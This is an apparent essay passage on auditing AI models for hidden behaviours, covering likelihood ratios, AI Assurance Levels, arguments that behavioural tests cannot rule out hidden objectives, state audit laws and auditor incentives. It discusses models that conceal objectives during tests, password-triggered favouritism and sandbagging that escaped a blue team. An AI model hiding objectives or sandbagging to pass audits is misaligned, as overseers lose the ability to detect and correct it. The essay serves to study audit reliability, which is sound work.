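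| The probability of this behaviour is below a stated figure. | The same trial, a prior, and a judgement about whether the trial results carry over to this model |
| The model does not have this behaviour. | A method that cannot miss it |

An auditor who asked the model only three questions could truthfully report that she found no hidden behaviour, so that statement alone gives the manager no reason to change his 10% estimate.

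At the other extreme, the auditor can almost never claim that a hidden behaviour is absent. Even if she had caught all 299 altered models in a trial, her miss rate could still be 1%. She can sometimes claim absence within a fixed list of outputs if she checks every one. For example, if she had the model write one letter about each of the hospital's 2,000 drugs and read them all, she could say that none of those letters was dangerous. That claim would not cover the letters the model will write next year, which are the ones the manager wants to know about.

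### Two statements she could sign

Suppose the manager fears that the model secretly favours one drug company, and the auditor uses an automated procedure that is cheap enough to repeat 200 times. She could report the result together with her record:

> We examined version 4.2 of the model for one behaviour, secretly favouring a drug company in letters to patients, and found no sign of it. Before the audit, we tested our procedure on 200 copies of the model, which another team gave us in random order. That team had trained 100 copies to favour a company and conceal this, and had given the other 100 harmless extra training. Our procedure flagged 90 of the first group and 5 of the second. The test did not cover models that favour a company only when given a password.

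A clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.10/0.95, or about 0.11, which would lower the manager's 10% prior to 1.2%. He has to supply the prior himself and decide whether the trial applies to his model. According to the last sentence of the statement, he should not apply the 1.2% to password-triggered favouritism.

She could go further and state a probability:

> We put the probability that version 4.2 secretly favours a drug company at about 2.5%. We started from the hospital's estimate of 10%. We think there is a one in five chance that our trial results do not apply to this model, in which case we would expect to catch only 30% of models with the behaviour. Even if our error rates are as high as is plausible given the trial results, the probability is below 4%.

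Her average miss rate is now 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.70, or 22%, so the ratio is 0.22/0.95, or 0.23. By the 5% convention used earlier, the trial is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 16% and a false-alarm rate of up to about 10%. With those rates the result is 3.2%, so she can say "below 4%".

Two of her inputs, her prior and the chance that the results don't carry over, are judgements that the trial can't test. A colleague who put that chance at one in two would get 4.5%, which is above her limit. A reader who started from a prior of 50% would get 19%. She should therefore print the ratio of 0.23 next to her conclusion, so that readers can apply it to their own priors.

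### What the AI Assurance Levels measure

Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit report should state one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of the system, and some internal information | No evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that are hard to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
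| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to internals, part of the training data, staff interviews | The company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release procedure | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to models, training data and decisions | The company carried out no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Collusion; tampering with the monitoring itself |
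| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; also hardware checks, surprise inspections and several independent teams | The company kept to agreed limits on dangerous training, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for the most capable systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for leading companies. They estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

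This scheme has four levels of assurance, while accountants have two, limited and reasonable. Its lowest level is named after the accountants' limited assurance, and Brundage and colleagues accept that some professions wouldn't call such a short engagement an audit. Its highest level has no counterpart in accounting and draws on the verification of arms control treaties.

As the levels rise, the auditor relies less on trusting the company. At AAL-1 she takes its statements largely at face value, while at AAL-4 she assumes that it has ample resources and is trying to cheat. This scale is sensible for catching a dishonest company, but a model with a hidden behaviour may deceive an honest company too. None of the four example conclusions is about hidden behaviour, and even at AAL-3 the remaining uncertainties include unknown weaknesses in the best available alignment techniques.

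The descriptions of the levels don't require auditors to measure how often their methods miss a behaviour the model has. Brundage and colleagues do want methods strong enough to bring out a model's true abilities, and records detailed enough for another auditor to repeat the work. They also suggest measuring how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. That would expose careless or eccentric auditors, but not a blind spot that auditors share.

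If the manager learns that his auditor worked at AAL-2, he knows she had some access to the model's internals, but not whether she catches nine bad models in ten or one in five. AuditBench showed that good tools don't guarantee a good audit, so he should ask for her trial results as well as the level.

Any clean report should also follow Brundage and colleagues' proposal that each conclusion list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and lapse when one of them changes materially. This is why the two statements above name version 4.2. If the developer retrains the model the following month, neither statement covers the new version.

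### The argument against claims of absence

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioural tests can't establish that a model has no hidden objective, however well they are run. A model that hides an objective whenever it is tested leaves the same record as a model that never had one.

They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. They accept that behavioural tests are enough to put bounds on a model's bias or show that it has some ability. But they think a developer also needs evidence from inside the model to claim that it has no hidden objective or doesn't deceive.

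Their argument is correct for a model that hides its objective perfectly, but not every bad model will. Let f be the share of bad models that would behave well in every test. The miss rate can't be lower than f, and specificity can't exceed 100%, so the clean-result likelihood ratio can't be lower than f. If f is one in five, a behavioural audit that catches all the other bad models can lower the manager's probability that the model is bad from 10% to 2.2% at best. If f is one half, the best it can do is 5.3%. The auditor therefore can't claim that a hidden objective is absent, and f sets a minimum for any probability the auditor states. Nobody knows f, so the manager should distrust very small probabilities based on behaviour alone.

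Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot in which developers would back up a specific claim with three kinds of internal evidence:

- a probe that reads the relevant property from the model's internal activity
- an experiment that disables parts of the model to find which ones produce the behaviour
- a comparison of the model before and after safety training, to show that the training produced the relevant structure

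An independent verifier would try to reproduce each result inside a secure computing environment and publish the outcome even if the attempt failed. This publishing rule stops a developer from showing only the checks that went well.

The pilot would still fall short of what the manager needs. It must be limited to claims that a test can settle, such as the claim that the model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. Nobody can settle in the same way whether a model has some unknown objective. The probe must reach an AUROC of at least 0.95, but if it errs as auditor A did earlier, a clean result at that AUROC would lower a 10% prior probability of hidden behaviour only to 1.1%.

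The evidence that internal methods are ready is also mixed. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers with a 1% false-alarm rate, but the five probes described earlier did far worse on unfamiliar kinds of deception. They also cite AuditBench and the overt-saboteur exercise as signs that internal evidence is becoming practical. Yet the most successful tool in AuditBench had the model continue raw text, and the researcher who identified the saboteurs did so by reading transcripts.

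Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection to their proposal is that internal evidence may be just as fragile. A probe can give the same reading twice without measuring anything that matters for safety. They hope three independent kinds of evidence will make this less likely. If the pilot fails, they want governments to narrow the claims they ask for.

### Deciding on weak evidence

A more practical reply is that the manager has to decide whether to use the model, and waiting for better science is also a decision. If a bad model would do L times as much harm as a needless delay, Kaur's rule allows him to go ahead only when the odds that it is bad are at most 1 to L. Without an audit, his odds are 1 to 9, so L can be at most 9. A weak audit with a likelihood ratio of 0.5 changes the odds to 1 to 18, which raises the limit on L to 18. If he thinks L is about 15, he should wait without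 the audit but may go ahead with it, despite the remaining 5.3% chance that the model is bad.

This defence works only if the auditor states the evidence honestly. Suppose L is 100 and the auditor writes "the model has no hidden behaviour" in the same weak report. If the manager takes this to mean a risk of 0.1%, he will go ahead. He would have been better off without the report, because waiting was the right choice both before and after the audit.

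Seth and Sankarapu are closer to this position than their title suggests. They want to keep behavioural tests but limit how much weight people put on them. They also say they would revise their view if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without looking inside the model. The disagreement is over whether readers will respect the limits stated in a carefully worded report, and an auditor can help by putting the miss rate in the same sentence as the finding.

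### What auditors have to sign by law

Seth and Sankarapu write that governments now demand evidence that hidden objectives are absent, but this is partly their interpretation. In their analysis, California's 2025 law on frontier AI explicitly requires developers to publish a report on catastrophic risks and to disclose serious incidents. They infer that such a report would mean little unless the developer could rule out dangers such as hidden objectives. They acknowledge that many rules are designed to check a developer's procedures because nobody can verify the outcome completely.

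Illinois has gone further than California by requiring an audit. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes the state's new act as the first in the United States to make large AI developers hire outside auditors. The requirement starts in 2028 and applies to companies that train models with very large amounts of computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million.

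The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines the auditor's task as an "independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". Those requirements include publishing and following a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls and explain her methods. The lead auditor then signs to certify the results.

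The auditor therefore attests that the company followed a process. Suppose the company promises in its framework to run a set of tests for hidden objectives, and runs them all. If those tests catch only 20% of bad models and never raise a false alarm, a pass lowers the manager's probability that the model is bad from 10% to 8.2%. The auditor can still truthfully certify full compliance. Under the act, she may include the tests' measured miss rate when she describes her methods, but she doesn't have to.

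The act defines catastrophic risk as a serious danger to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. A model that secretly favours a drug company would probably fall outside this definition. The act also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they make them reasonably and in good faith. A developer would be taking a legal risk if it presented a compliance audit as proof that its model had no dangerous hidden goals.

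California has since passed a law regulating AI auditors. According to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public register of AI auditors by 2029, and unregistered people may not then carry out the audits the law covers. Each report must include a signed and dated statement that the auditor followed the law's provisions. The Illinois auditor instead signs that the developer followed the rules, but neither signature means that a behaviour is absent. The journalist Richard Ramos reports that California's governor signed a companion law, SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems comply with state law.

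Seth and Sankarapu judge, from secondary sources, that the evidence accepted under the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose models is behavioural and that outsiders can only partly verify the resulting claims. They are more positive about Singapore's AI Verify, a set of tests and a questionnaire, because its claims are mostly about properties that tests can measure, such as bias and robustness.

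Attesting to a process is still useful, because the auditor's record of catching 90 altered models in 100 applies to the manager's model only if the auditor used the same procedure on it. Somebody has to confirm that she did.

### Less work, more clean reports

An auditor who does less work finds fewer problems and so writes more clean reports. *Audit the Auditors* (Gao, Lu and Yang, 2026) includes this effect in an economic model of financial auditing, where sound companies always get a clean report and the auditor's effort is her probability of catching a bad company. The table applies these assumptions to 1,000 AI models, of which 100 are bad.

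| Bad models she catches | Clean reports she issues | Probability of hidden behaviour after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 910 | 1.1% |
| 50% | 950 | 5.3% |
| 10% | 990 | 9.1% |
| None | 1,000 | 10% |

The manager sees the clean report but not the effort behind it. If he believes his auditor catches 90% of bad models when she catches only 10%, he will underestimate the risk about eightfold.

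Gao and colleagues also work out how much effort she will choose to make. She loses an amount L if somebody discovers that she cleared a bad company, and a is the chance of that discovery. Extra effort becomes steadily more expensive, at a rate k. She keeps working until a little more effort would cost as much as it saves her in expected losses, which gives:

effort = probability that the company is bad × a × L / k

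If nobody checks her clean reports, a is zero, so she makes no effort and clears everyone. The formula also shows that she has less reason to look hard when faults are rare. Suppose L is nine-tenths of k and others discover 80% of her mistakes. If half of all companies are bad, as Gao and colleagues assume, she catches 36% of the bad ones. If only 10% are bad, as the manager estimates, she catches 7% of them, and her clean report lowers his estimate from 10% to 9.3%.

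The model leaves out professional pride and the value of a good reputation, so real auditors probably work harder than this. But it shows a weakness in rules about payment. Illinois forbids developers from making an auditor's fee depend on her findings, which removes one reason to write a clean report. The auditor in the model doesn't have that reason either, yet she still does too little, because checking takes effort and her mistakes are rarely discovered. Brundage and colleagues add that even with a fixed fee, an auditor may expect to get more work from the same company if her report is favourable.

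Gao and colleagues compare two ways of checking auditors. Peer reviewers use their expertise to decide which clean reports look doubtful, while official inspectors commit in advance to a certain amount of checking. Peer review works better only if the reviewers' suspicions are accurate enough. A clean transcript from an AI audit gives reviewers little evidence on which to base suspicions, which favours setting the amount of inspection in advance. Brundage and colleagues recommend an oversight body that could have a second auditor repeat some audits.

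Repeating an audit reveals laziness, but not a blind spot both auditors share. A high count of hours doesn't show that an audit would catch a sandbagging model either, since the blue team in the sandbagging game spent 240 person-hours and still cleared one. Blind seeding gives an auditor a stronger reason to work hard, because the organisers will find out about every altered model she clears.
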